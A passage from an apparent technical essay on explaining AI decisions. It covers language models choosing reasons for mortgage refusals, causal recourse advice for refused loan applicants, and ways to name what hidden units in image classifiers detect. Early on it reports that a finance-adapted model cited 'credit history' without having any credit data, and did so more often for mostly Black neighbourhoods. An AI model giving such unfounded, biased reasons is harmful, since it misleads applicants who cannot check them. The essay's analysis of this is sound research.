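Mortgage refusals would be a better test for lending, because lenders have recorded the reasons for real decisions. Agarwal and colleagues gave 8,373 refused applications to four small language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and asked them to approve or deny each one and to select reasons from the nine standard codes. They measured overlap as the number of codes chosen by both the lender and the model, divided by the number chosen by either. If the lender gave only "debt-to-income ratio" and the model added "collateral" and "credit history",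 the overlap would be one third. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

Some of the models' reasons had no basis in the application. The records given to the models contained no credit information, yet a model adapted for finance selected "credit history" in 53% of its denials for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Georgia. When the researchers kept the applicants' finances the same but substituted details of a mostly white neighbourhood, the figure fell to 46%. Credit history sounds like an ordinary reason to refuse a loan, so an applicant could not tell that the model had not been given their credit record.

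The low overlap does not show that lenders' explanations need more information than their decisions. The models were not trained on lenders' codes, and one of them chose so many codes per refusal that its overlap was bound to be low. The public records also leave out credit scores, savings and length of employment, which underwriters routinely consider, so the lenders made their decisions with information the researchers did not have.

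A lender could run the proper test on its own records by training a TED classifier on everything it had used to decide, with its officers' reasons as the explanations, and looking at which reasons the classifier still got wrong. "Unverifiable information" would be worth checking first, because it depends on whether anyone could confirm the applicant's documents, and the lender may never have entered that result as a feature.

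## Advice to a refused loan applicant, and the causal knowledge it needs

An applicant who knows why a lender refused the loan may still not know what to do next. Advice on what to do is the only kind of explanation that has been proven to require more than records like those in a training set, however many the lender has. It also requires knowledge of cause and effect, such as whether a raise would lead the applicant to save more. The proof does not cover statements about how the lender's model responds to different inputs, because anyone with access to the model can check those by running it.

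### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. If x is the applicant's record and h is the model, the explanation is the record x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x),

where d measures how far apart two records are.

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a lender who accepts anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. Another $5,000 of savings would close the gap, because savings count five times. Without more savings, the applicant would need a salary of $100,000.

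Finding these answers requires only the model and the applicant's record. It may also do much to meet a legal duty. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* reports on a February 2025 case in which an Austrian telephone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. It added that telling her how much a change in those data would have altered the result could be a suitable way to do this. A company can work that out without knowing how people come to have savings.

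Designers usually add a little outside knowledge to the search for changes that would get a loan approved, since an unrestricted search might return advice to become younger. Karimi and colleagues sort features into three kinds: those nobody can change, such as race; those that change only when other things, such as salary or savings, change, as a credit score does; and those the applicant can act on directly, such as a bank balance. Loan records don't include these distinctions, so somebody has to supply them.

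### What happens when the applicant acts

Recourse means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a record the lender would accept, but an applicant who changes one feature may change others too.

Suppose that people in the applicant's position save according to the rule

savings = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U is a personal constant that covers everything else affecting their savings. Predicting the result of a raise then takes three steps:

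1. Work out the applicant's constant from the current record: U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the savings: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough. But if salary has no effect on savings, the same raise brings the score only to 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, and the lender refuses the applicant again.

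| What the applicant does | If a raise increases savings | If a raise leaves savings alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a salary of $85,000 | Savings $28,000, score 225,000, accepted | Savings $25,000, score 210,000, refused |
| Gets a salary of $100,000 | Savings $32,500, score 262,500, accepted | Savings $25,000, score 225,000, accepted |
| Adds $5,000 to savings | Savings $30,000, score 225,000, accepted | Savings $30,000, score 225,000, accepted |

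More generally, if each extra dollar of salary adds b dollars to savings, the raise the applicant needs is

25,000 / (1 + 5b).

The applicant would need a raise of $10,000 when b is 0.3 and $25,000 when b is zero. A raise could also reduce savings, for example if the better job is in a more expensive city. At b = −0.1 the applicant would need a raise of $50,000, and at −0.2 or below no raise would be enough.

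*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a similar example in which the side effect hurts the applicant. A lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If spending stayed the same, an extra 0.5 of income would be enough. If the applicant would spend half of any extra income, the increase has to be 1, and if they would spend all of it, earning more won't help.

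Karimi and colleagues proved that a person who acts on a counterfactual explanation will, in general, end up with exactly the record it describes only if the features they change do not affect the others. They conclude that otherwise the explanation cannot guarantee success. The applicant may still succeed. For example, a salary of $100,000 works in both columns of the table because the only possible side effect there is helpful.

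Advice also depends on how hard each action is. Karimi and colleagues estimate that the $10,000 raise takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000, because they divide each change by the feature's range. Many applicants would find it easier to save the $5,000. One action can also change several inputs at once. Moving to a better-paid job raises income but resets the length of employment, which many lenders also consider.

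### Two causal stories that fit the same records

A lender might hope to learn from its records whether a raise increases savings. But the records can be identical in both cases. Let D be an unrecorded fact about each person, such as the effect of their upbringing on how they handle work and money, measured in dollars. Compare two sets of equations:

- In the first, salary = D and savings = 0.3 × salary + U.
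- In the second, salary = D and savings = 0.3 × D + U.

If nobody intervenes, salary equals D for everyone, so both sets of equations produce identical records, in which people with higher salaries have higher savings. If an employer raises the applicant's salary to $85,000, D stays at 75,000, because the raise does not change anyone's upbringing. Savings rise from $25,000 to $28,000 under the first set of equations but stay at $25,000 under the second. We cannot learn which set is true by collecting more records of the same kind.

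A model can predict whether people will repay from their salaries and savings without information about which causal explanation is correct. It would learn the same thing from the same records and could be equally accurate in either case.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three levels of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished:

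- Questions about observations ask what tends to go with what, such as how much people who earn $85,000 have saved.
- Questions about interventions ask what would happen if somebody changed something, such as how much people would save if their employers set their salaries to $85,000.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened to a particular case if something had been different, given what did happen.

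The theorem uses a structural causal model to represent the world. The model has an equation for each recorded variable, which gives its value in terms of other recorded variables and unrecorded background factors, and it also includes the probabilities of those factors. For almost every such model, there is another that agrees with it on every question at one level but disagrees on some question at the next level up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The only substantial condition is that the equations can be solved in some order, so no two variables can each determine the other.

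For the step from observations to interventions, Bareinboim and colleagues show that every model, not just almost every model, has an alternative that fits all the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. Their proof often constructs this alternative in the same way as the second set of equations above, with a hidden common cause that accounts for the whole association.

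Observations can mislead badly. In one of their invented examples, the survival rate was 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug looked helpful because doctors had given it to the patients who stood to benefit most. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

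*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a description of fixed length can be enough to answer every question about observations, but answering questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with the square of the number of variables, even with unlimited observational data. This is a worst case, and a real lending model might need far fewer bits.

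### How far the proof supports the hypothesis

The loan example establishes the weaker form of the hypothesis. If the 0.3 rule holds for everybody, an applicant's record determines the right advice, so H(E | X, Y) is zero. The lender lacks one piece of general knowledge, which it could learn once and use for every applicant. If half the applicants would save part of a raise and half would not, the strong form holds too. Two applicants with identical records could then need different salaries, $85,000 and $100,000, and the record would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which salary an applicant needs.

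This matters only if advice counts as explanation. Weber, Shrestha and Johs use the word broadly enough to include advice, but Karimi and colleagues describe their proposal as a shift from explanations to interventions.

Even then, the lender does not always have to supply the causal knowledge. It could tell the applicant that a salary of $75,000 with savings of $30,000 would qualify under the model, as would $85,000 with $28,000, and let the applicant decide how to reach either one. Most people know better than the lender whether they would save part of a raise. They are less likely to know how closing a credit card would affect an external risk score, so this approach works only for features they understand.

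Partial knowledge may be enough as well. Somebody who knows only that a raise will not reduce the applicant's savings can safely recommend a salary of $100,000. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result, since much of the research on causation studies which modest assumptions allow conclusions about interventions. Knowing which variables can affect which others is often enough, and so is an experiment or something close to one. For example, a lender could look at people whose pay rose because of a new minimum wage, since that cause has little to do with their upbringing. But both the causal knowledge and the experiment would add information missing from the original loan records, as the hypothesis predicts.

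Training and advising also differ less in the knowledge they need once applicants follow the advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models a lender whose recommendations change both the applicants' features and their underlying outcomes. A classifier trained on the old records may be wrong about the new applicants, so keeping it accurate can require some of the same causal knowledge as giving the advice.

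### Advice based on imperfect causal knowledge

Karimi and colleagues tested their method on a German credit dataset. They assumed that gender and age affect the amount of credit, which affects how long repayment takes, and fitted equations to those relationships. One rejected applicant was a 32-year-old man with $1,938 of credit to repay over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this would take 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, advice that ignored causes took an average of 39% more effort with one type of classifier and 65% more with another.

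These savings are real only if the assumed causes are right, because the researchers used the same equations to choose the advice and to predict its results. They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known.

The companion paper by Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, begins with another negative result. If an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its success without knowing the true equations, and no amount of data, even from randomised experiments, can replace them. An example from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Their version is abstract, but the one here uses a course in budgeting.

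 Let I = 1 for someone who takes the course and I = 0 for someone who doesn't, and suppose the lender accepts anyone with a financial score W of at least 1. Two sets of equations are possible:

- In the first, W = I + U for everyone.
- In the second, W = U without the course and W = 1 − U with it.

U is again a personal constant, equally likely to be a given distance above or below zero. Both sets therefore predict the same spread of scores among people who take the course and among people who don't, so a randomised trial could not distinguish them. But someone who has not taken the course and scores 0.5 would go up to 1.5 under the first set and stay at 0.5 under the second. The second set is odd because the course reverses people's positions relative to the average, but only an assumption rules it out.

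Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim for advice with a high probability of success, not a guarantee. One of their methods assumes a certain form for the equations and averages over many that fit the data. The other does not assume a form, and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, relying on a single best guess at the equations often produced advice that failed or required larger changes than necessary. Both methods still need someone to specify which features affect which.

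Plečko and colleagues point out that some refused applicants act on the advice and apply again, so lenders could collect records of the same person before and after. These contain information that records of separate groups of people do not. In the linear case, with enough data, using the earlier record reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on the two occasions. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the variance by 64%.

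They also question whether advice should assume that everything else stays the same. In their example, a student scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1, and attending office hours adds 1 point. Her ability will be the same at the second attempt, but her sleep and stress may differ. Judging from her score alone, she has a 50% chance of passing if she attends. Her ability is a case fact that the exam record does not contain. If her tutor knew that she was able and had merely slept badly under stress, the same equations would put her chance at about 92%. (The paper gives 76%, but one line of the calculation counts her ability once instead of twice.)

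Plečko and colleagues had no real before-and-after records, so they simulated them from the FICO home-equity data. For 50 simulated applicants, predictions that used both records were closer to the true results than predictions that ignored the earlier one.

Sometimes even the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe a mortgage applicant whose data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, changing both savings and debt, works under both. Their method searches for such actions.

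A partly artificial loan study considered four causal graphs that fit the data equally well. When applicants could change their savings directly, the method found an action that worked under all four graphs for 937 of 1,000 applicants, and nearly 99% of those actions succeeded in the simulation. When applicants could not change their savings directly, it found such an action for only 200. Allowing four more graphs reduced this to 19. How much causal knowledge the advice needs therefore depends heavily on what the applicant can do.

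A harder test had 20 variables and 20 possible causal graphs. When an action had to work under all 20 graphs, the method produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it succeeded for 251. When an action had to work under only 16 of the graphs, the method produced advice for 436 people. All 436 actions passed the method's own checks, but only 184 succeeded, because the true graph could be among the four left out.

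Li and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor influences two features at once. This assumption rules out the hidden common cause in the salary example, so an action that works under every graph they consider could still fail for that applicant. They used simulated data because testing whether advice succeeds requires knowing the true causes. A lender could learn more by following up with real applicants who took its advice, including those it refused a second time.

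## Naming what an image classifier has learned with outside concepts

Some people want an explanation only to report what a network computed. Even that requires words for what the network responds to, and the names of its classes may not be enough. Researchers have taken additional words from annotated photographs, lists of common English words and Wikipedia. Longer lists have led to better names when they contained a more suitable word. The pictures researchers use to test the names matter as much, and pictures unlike the training data can make a wrong name look right.

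### Units that have no label

An image classifier passes a picture through several layers of small calculations, called units or neurons. Each unit produces a number, called its activation. The last layer has one unit per class, so those units are named after their classes, but the hidden units in earlier layers have no names. Suppose a network learns to tell ten kinds of scene apart, including streets and bathrooms. One of its hidden units may have a high activation for pictures of pedestrian crossings, although "crossing" is not a class and nobody marked crossings in the training data.

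To find out what a unit responds to, researchers show the network a collection of pictures, the probe data, and compare the unit's activations with the contents of each picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a collection called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. For each unit, they took the regions where it was most active (the top 0.5% of its activations) and measured how well these matched the regions labelled with each concept:

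score = area that is both active and labelled / area that is active, labelled or both.

If a unit's active regions cover 300 pixels, the lamps cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both, the score for "lamp" is 200 / (300 + 500 − 200) = 0.33. A unit was named after its highest-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low because two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other.

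Naming single units would make little sense if the information were spread evenly across a layer. Bau and colleagues tested this by mixing a layer's units at random without losing any of the layer's information. The number of different concepts they could match to single units fell by 80%, so the original units correspond to concepts people recognise more closely than random mixtures do.

Broden's list of concepts limited how good the names could be. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit would score badly if it responded to a concept absent from Broden, however clear that concept was to a person. Human raters accepted 71% of the program's names in the deepest of five layers but only 37% in the first, for which Broden had too few colours and textures. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the names that people had written for the same units. The program named one unit "crosswalk",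 while a person named it "horizontal lines". Both names fit a picture of a crossing, but only the second suggests that the unit would also respond to a striped shirt.

### Searching Wikipedia's categories for a description

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University wanted a much larger stock of names, and a search that people could follow. They used concept induction, a technique from formal logic. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a body of background knowledge K, and looks for a description E such that

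K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". The background knowledge must imply that the description fits every positive example, without implying that it fits any negative one. If no description meets both conditions, the program returns the closest ones it found.

The background knowledge takes the form of an ontology, a formal account of the concepts in a field and how they relate. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, by Confalonieri and Guizzardi, gives the example of a university. Every professor is a researcher and every researcher is a person, so a program can deduce that Mike is a person from the fact that he is a professor. An ontology can also contain rules about relations, such as that if Bob collaborates with Mike, then Mike collaborates with Bob. The paper describes three uses for ontologies in explainable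 AI. They can provide a shared model of what explanations consist of, as the Explanation Ontology of Chari and colleagues does. They can also supply common-sense knowledge, and they can help make an explanation more general or more specific to suit the reader.

Hitzler's group relied on that last ability. If three pictures that activate a unit show an oak, a pine and a maple, they share no tag, but a hierarchy that places all three under "tree" supplies a description that fits. The group took its hierarchy from Wikipedia's categories, which volunteers write. Some of these categories contain themselves through a chain of other categories. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that broke these loops and left 1,860,342 classes. Exact concept induction is too slow at this size because each candidate description requires many deductions, so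 the group used ECII, a faster program that works only with a class hierarchy and considers a limited range of descriptions.

### One unit, from activation to name

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, first applied the method to hidden units. The fuller account is by Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene in photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have tagged the objects in each picture. The network never received the tags. Its last hidden layer had 64 units, and they named each one as follows:

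1. They showed the network 1,370 pictures and recorded the unit's activation for each.
2. Pictures that reached at least 80% of the unit's highest activation became the positive examples, and those at 20% or below became the negative ones.
3. They linked each picture to the Wikipedia hierarchy through its tags, so a picture tagged "door" became an example of the class "door".
4. ECII searched for classes, or pairs of classes, that fit the positive pictures and not the negative ones.
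5. The description with the highest coverage, meaning the share of all these pictures that it sorted correctly, became the proposed name.

The winning name for unit 1 was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. To check it, the researchers downloaded 233 new pictures from a Google Images search for that name. They showed the network 186 of them, and 165 (89%) activated the unit, compared with 29% of the pictures found using other units' names. They treated a name as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the unit.

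As a second check, they used the other 47 pictures to test statistically whether the unit's activations were higher for crossings than for other pictures. The average activation was 4.17 for crossings and 0.67 for the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the pictures of crossings that did not activate the unit were computer-generated, and one was a photograph that showed mainly sky and a sign. Some pictures without a crossing did activate it, perhaps because they contained other parts of a road.

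The second check matters because a unit that activated for every picture would pass the first whatever its name. The unit named "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway) activated for 96% of the pictures of central reservations and for 85% of the others. The 2024 paper's captions define activation as reaching 80% of the unit's maximum, but *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists the same percentages as activations of any size above zero. With a threshold of 40% of the maximum, only 20% of the other pictures activated this unit.

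Coverage poorly predicted which names would pass the first check. Fifty of the 64 units were active, and every proposed name had a coverage of at least 0.96, yet only 20 passed. The name "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 new pictures activated the unit. One reason is that coverage counts correct rejections. If 10 pictures are positive and 990 are negative, a description that fits no picture still correctly rejects the 990 and scores 0.99. With a very large number of classes, one is also more likely to fit by chance.

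### What people made of the descriptions

Widmer and colleagues had already tested whether such descriptions made sense to people. For their first experiment, they made 45 pairs of picture sets from ADE20K. Each set showed eight examples of one kind of scene, so a pair might contrast supermarkets with restaurants. A description was a list of up to seven concepts present in the first set and absent from the second, and each pair had three such lists. ECII produced one from the object tags, and three people who looked at the pictures supplied another. ECII also produced the third, semi-random list, but only after the researchers had shuffled the pictures between the two sets, so it named things in the pictures but did not separate the scenes.

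Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two lists at a time and chose the more accurate. The analysis covered 296 of them:

| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human and ECII | Human | 87% |
| ECII and semi-random | ECII | 87% |
| Human and semi-random | Human | 97% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. People preferred ECII's list to the human one by 75 choices to 23 for poolrooms and driveways, but they preferred the semi-random list to ECII's by 74 to 24 for valleys and yards.

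The second experiment measured how well people did a task, which is better evidence than their preferences. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise 16 kinds of scene from object tags, then produced lists describing how its mistakes differed from its correct answers. For instance, the pictures it mistook for kitchens might include offices with a microwave oven. A hundred people each tried to match lists to the right set of pictures. On a scale where guessing scores 0, they scored between 1.7 and 2.1 with ECII's lists and between 3.1 and 15.3 with human-written lists, depending on the type of mistake.

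Neither experiment tested whether the Wikipedia hierarchy helped. The semi-random lists drew on the same hierarchy, so ECII's advantage over them shows only that it had the pictures sorted into the right sets. The natural comparison would be a list of the tags that best separated the two sets, chosen without the hierarchy. Such a list might have done better than ECII's, because the hierarchy tended to produce abstract themes while people named objects. For the second experiment, Widmer and colleagues removed ECII's less concrete concepts before showing anyone the lists.

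Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, reused the 45 pairs to compare ECII with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Both received the same object tags. People preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's 63% of the time, and human lists to GPT-4's 69% of the time. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of text, so broader knowledge may have helped. It may also have been better at choosing words that people like, and a vote on accuracy cannot rule that out. The study did not involve explaining a trained network, so a good list only had to describe the pictures.

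### Did a larger vocabulary give better names?

To name hidden units, Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction against both GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022). CLIP is a model trained on pictures with their captions, and it can score how well any word fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect uses it to score each probe picture against every word on a list, then picks the word whose scores rise and fall most closely with the unit's activations. The probe pictures need no tags, and the list can contain any words. This comparison used the 20,000 most common English words.

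GPT-4 had confirmed names for the most units, 27, compared with 20 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect. But many of GPT-4's names were repeats, so concept induction had the most different names, 19, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. The second check removed one unit from concept induction's total and two from GPT-4's. The table shows some names for the same units, with the share of each name's pictures that activated the unit.

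| Unit | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crosswalk (89%) | Restaurants (32%) | Street scene (92%) |
| 8 | Shower stall and cistern (100%) | Restaurants (24%) | Bathroom (99%) |
| 25 | Spatula and nuts (2%) | Restaurants (13%) | Kitchen (22%) |
| 41 | Open fireplace and coffee table (89%) | Bedroom (65%) | Living room (95%) |
| 49 | Footboard and chain (89%) | Bedroom (96%) | Bedroom (96%) |

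Dalal and colleagues count the greater variety of names as a success for rich background knowledge. But 13 of GPT-4's 27 confirmed names are themselves classes the network had learned to recognise, such as "bathroom", and these names may be more faithful. Oikarinen and Weng found that units just before the output often represent much the same concept as the class they are most strongly connected to. A unit that responds to bathrooms in general will also respond to pictures of shower stalls and cisterns, because most of those pictures show bathrooms. To find out whether "bathroom" or "cistern" is the better name, someone would have to show the unit a cistern in a shop or a bathroom without a cistern.

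The comparison also changed several things at once. The prompt allowed GPT-4 to name either objects or a general scenario, which would encourage answers like "street scene". CLIP-Dissect had no object tags and named seven different units "restaurants". It may have worked poorly on this network, since Oikarinen and Weng judged its names a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units in their own tests. Dalal and colleagues left varying the size of the hierarchy for future work.

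Concept induction effectively chose from fewer than the nearly two million names, because a class can fit a picture only if somebody tagged an object in the picture that belongs to that class. Most of the winning names are ordinary objects, such as "soap_dispenser" and "coffee_table", which the tags may well have supplied without Wikipedia. In another test, the same researchers found little difference between the vocabularies. They trained simple classifiers to detect each proposed concept from the activations of all 64 units together. Average accuracy was about 92% for the concepts from both concept induction and CLIP-Dissect, and 88% for those from GPT-4.

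Oikarinen and Weng provide cleaner evidence because they varied the list and the probe pictures separately. They tested CLIP-Dissect on the output units of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The right name for an output unit is its class, so they measured how close each proposed name was in meaning to the class name, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Probe pictures | List of names | Closeness to the right name |
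|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.37 |
| ImageNet and Broden | 20,000 words | 0.52 |

Going from 3,000 to 20,000 words clearly helped, but the shortest list in the table, the class names, was by far the best because it was certain to contain the right answers. A larger list therefore helps when nobody knows which words are needed, as is usually the case with hidden units. The class names came from the network's own training data, so these units needed no outside vocabulary.

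Outside knowledge can also help through the program that matches names to pictures. In a separate test on a scene classifier, Oikarinen and Weng gave CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection the same pictures and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, even though only Network Dissection could use the human labels on the pictures. Since both methods used the same concepts, the advantage had to come from CLIP and the matching procedure.

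### When the probe pictures mislead

In the lower half of the table, the list stays at 20,000 words and the pictures change. Replacing ImageNet photographs with those in Broden or CIFAR-100 hurt the results as much as cutting the list to a few thousand words. CIFAR-100 consists of tiny pictures in 100 classes, a poor match for the network's training pictures. With the 1,000 class names as the list, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the output units correctly using ImageNet pictures, 71% using Broden and 46% using CIFAR-100. Adding Broden's pictures to ImageNet's made almost no difference, so more variety did not help once the set already included the right kind of picture.

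CLIP made it possible to name some units without pictures of the concept they detect. Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect identified the exact breed for 46 of the 118 dog units and the species for 22 of the 59 bird units. It recognised two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Both the network and CLIP can register a slight resemblance between a dinosaur and a heron, and enough slight resemblances can identify the right word. Network Dissection cannot do this because it needs labelled pictures of the concept itself.

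In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how probe data affect several explanation methods. They applied Network Dissection to the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of the Broden dataset. Of 123 units, 60 received very different names. One was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and another was named "tent" and "bus", respectively.

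A second method explained each class with the concepts that best predicted it. For the class "hockey arena", these were grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards when the method used ADE20K, but playthings and roads when it used Pascal. The network was the same both times, so at least one of the explanations described it poorly. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected that the explanations differed because the two collections contain different mixes of pictures. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K's. The collections also use different labels ("bus" in one and "autobus" in the other), so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of changing the pictures from that of changing the vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng's results show that the choice of pictures alone can cause much of the problem.

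The crosswalk unit has the same problem. In their paper on error margins, Dalal and colleagues measured how often pictures without the named object activated a unit, using pictures from Google and from ADE20K. Counting only activations above 20% of the maximum, they found a rate for the crosswalk unit of 6.8% with Google's pictures and 16.4% with ADE20K's. Someone relying on the Google figure would have underestimated this unit's error rate by more than half, although most of the other units they list did better on ADE20K.

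Even an accurate figure for how many other pictures activate a unit doesn't show how often the unit's name will be wrong, because that also depends on how common the named thing is. For a unit named "buffet", 12.4% of Google's other pictures passed the same threshold. Dalal and colleagues mistakenly conclude that when the unit activates this strongly, "buffet" will be wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and all of them activate the unit, about 123 of the other 990 will activate it too. The name would then be wrong for 123 of 133 activations, or about 92%.

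Combining units reduces such errors. Three units each responded to skyscrapers but also activated for at least half of the other pictures. All three activated together for 95% of the skyscrapers and 29% of the other pictures. Requiring a fourth unit to activate as well lowered the 29% to 13%, but the combination then missed one in five skyscrapers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using probe pictures with a distribution similar to the training data's. A word such as "crosswalk" can still come from anywhere, as long as the pictures used to test it resemble those the network learned from. Getting both outside vocabulary and suitable pictures is difficult, because few large collections have labels for many concepts.

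### Concepts that are too hard, or too many

Saying that a network labelled a picture "bathroom" because it contains a toilet assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a simple model could learn each concept from the features of a standard image network. They used a score that adjusts for how rare a concept is, with 100% for perfect recognition. The median score was 7.6% for concepts from the Broden dataset and 37.5% for the scene classes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom" scored 43%, while the five concepts chosen to explain it ranged from 40% for "toilet" to 10% for "screen door".

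It is therefore more likely that screen doors tend to appear in bathroom pictures than that the network recognises a screen door first and infers a bathroom from it. The same doubt applies to "shower stall and cistern" as the name of a hidden unit. But the scores are not conclusive, because each scene class had thousands of training pictures while many of Broden's concepts had few, and small objects are hard for any network to find in a picture. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat being easy to learn as necessary for a correct explanation, but not sufficient.

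The paper also reports a study of how many concepts people can handle. The 125 participants marked which concepts were present in a picture. A program used their answers to score four possible classes, and the participants then guessed which class the network had chosen.

| Explanation | Time per picture | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17 seconds | 72% | 65% |
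| 16 concepts | 28 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| 10 example pictures | 12 seconds | not applicable | 60% |

A prediction counted as correct if it followed from the concepts people had marked. With more concepts, people took longer and overlooked more, but their predictions hardly changed. All three lists were barely better than example pictures, which took less time. Ramaswamy and colleagues set the upper limit at 32 concepts mainly because of what people preferred. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody tried the prediction task with 64 concepts, so the study does not show that performance collapses at some point.

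This limit applies only to the concepts a person has to read. Concept induction can search a huge number of classes and still present one or two words. Some earlier methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues reviewed used more than a thousand concepts in their explanations, too many for a reader to check.

### Beyond fixed lists

Several papers from 2026 extend this work. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) repeats the group's procedure with a different network and another collection of photographs, SUN2012. Of 64 units, 32 passed the 80% check, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. This success rate was higher than in the earlier study, but it is unclear why, because both the pictures and the network had changed. As in the earlier study, units could also activate for pictures that didn't show the concept they were named after. One unit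 named "snowy_mountain" activated for 95% of pictures of snowy mountains and 53% of other pictures.

Newer methods put more effort into checking names. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) tests each proposed name by measuring how often pictures of it activate the unit, and whether that rate changes with the kind of picture. *LINE* (2026) does not use a fixed list of names. A language model proposes a description, an image generator draws pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the description's score. The language model can then propose another description. Almost any phrase can therefore be a name, including ones no annotator has used. But generated pictures are also probe data, and they may differ from the photographs a network learned from. For example, most of the crossings that failed to activate the crosswalk unit were computer-generated.

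In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) replaced object names with measurements of edges, texture and other visual properties. They studied networks that classify photographs of crops. These networks can learn to rely on the background, and an object tag such as "leaf" would be useless for describing what a network detects in a patch of soil. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model given only eight background pixels from each picture of a leaf was right 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing.

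A program calculates these measurements from the picture, so, like the debt-to-income ratio, they contain no new facts. The idea that coarseness or contrast is worth measuring comes from outside. The researchers tested 48,013 pairings of a unit with a property on pictures they had held back, and 27.4% passed. The pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep layers. Network Dissection had found more colours and textures in early layers and more objects in late ones, so a suitable vocabulary probably depends on the layer as well as the subject.

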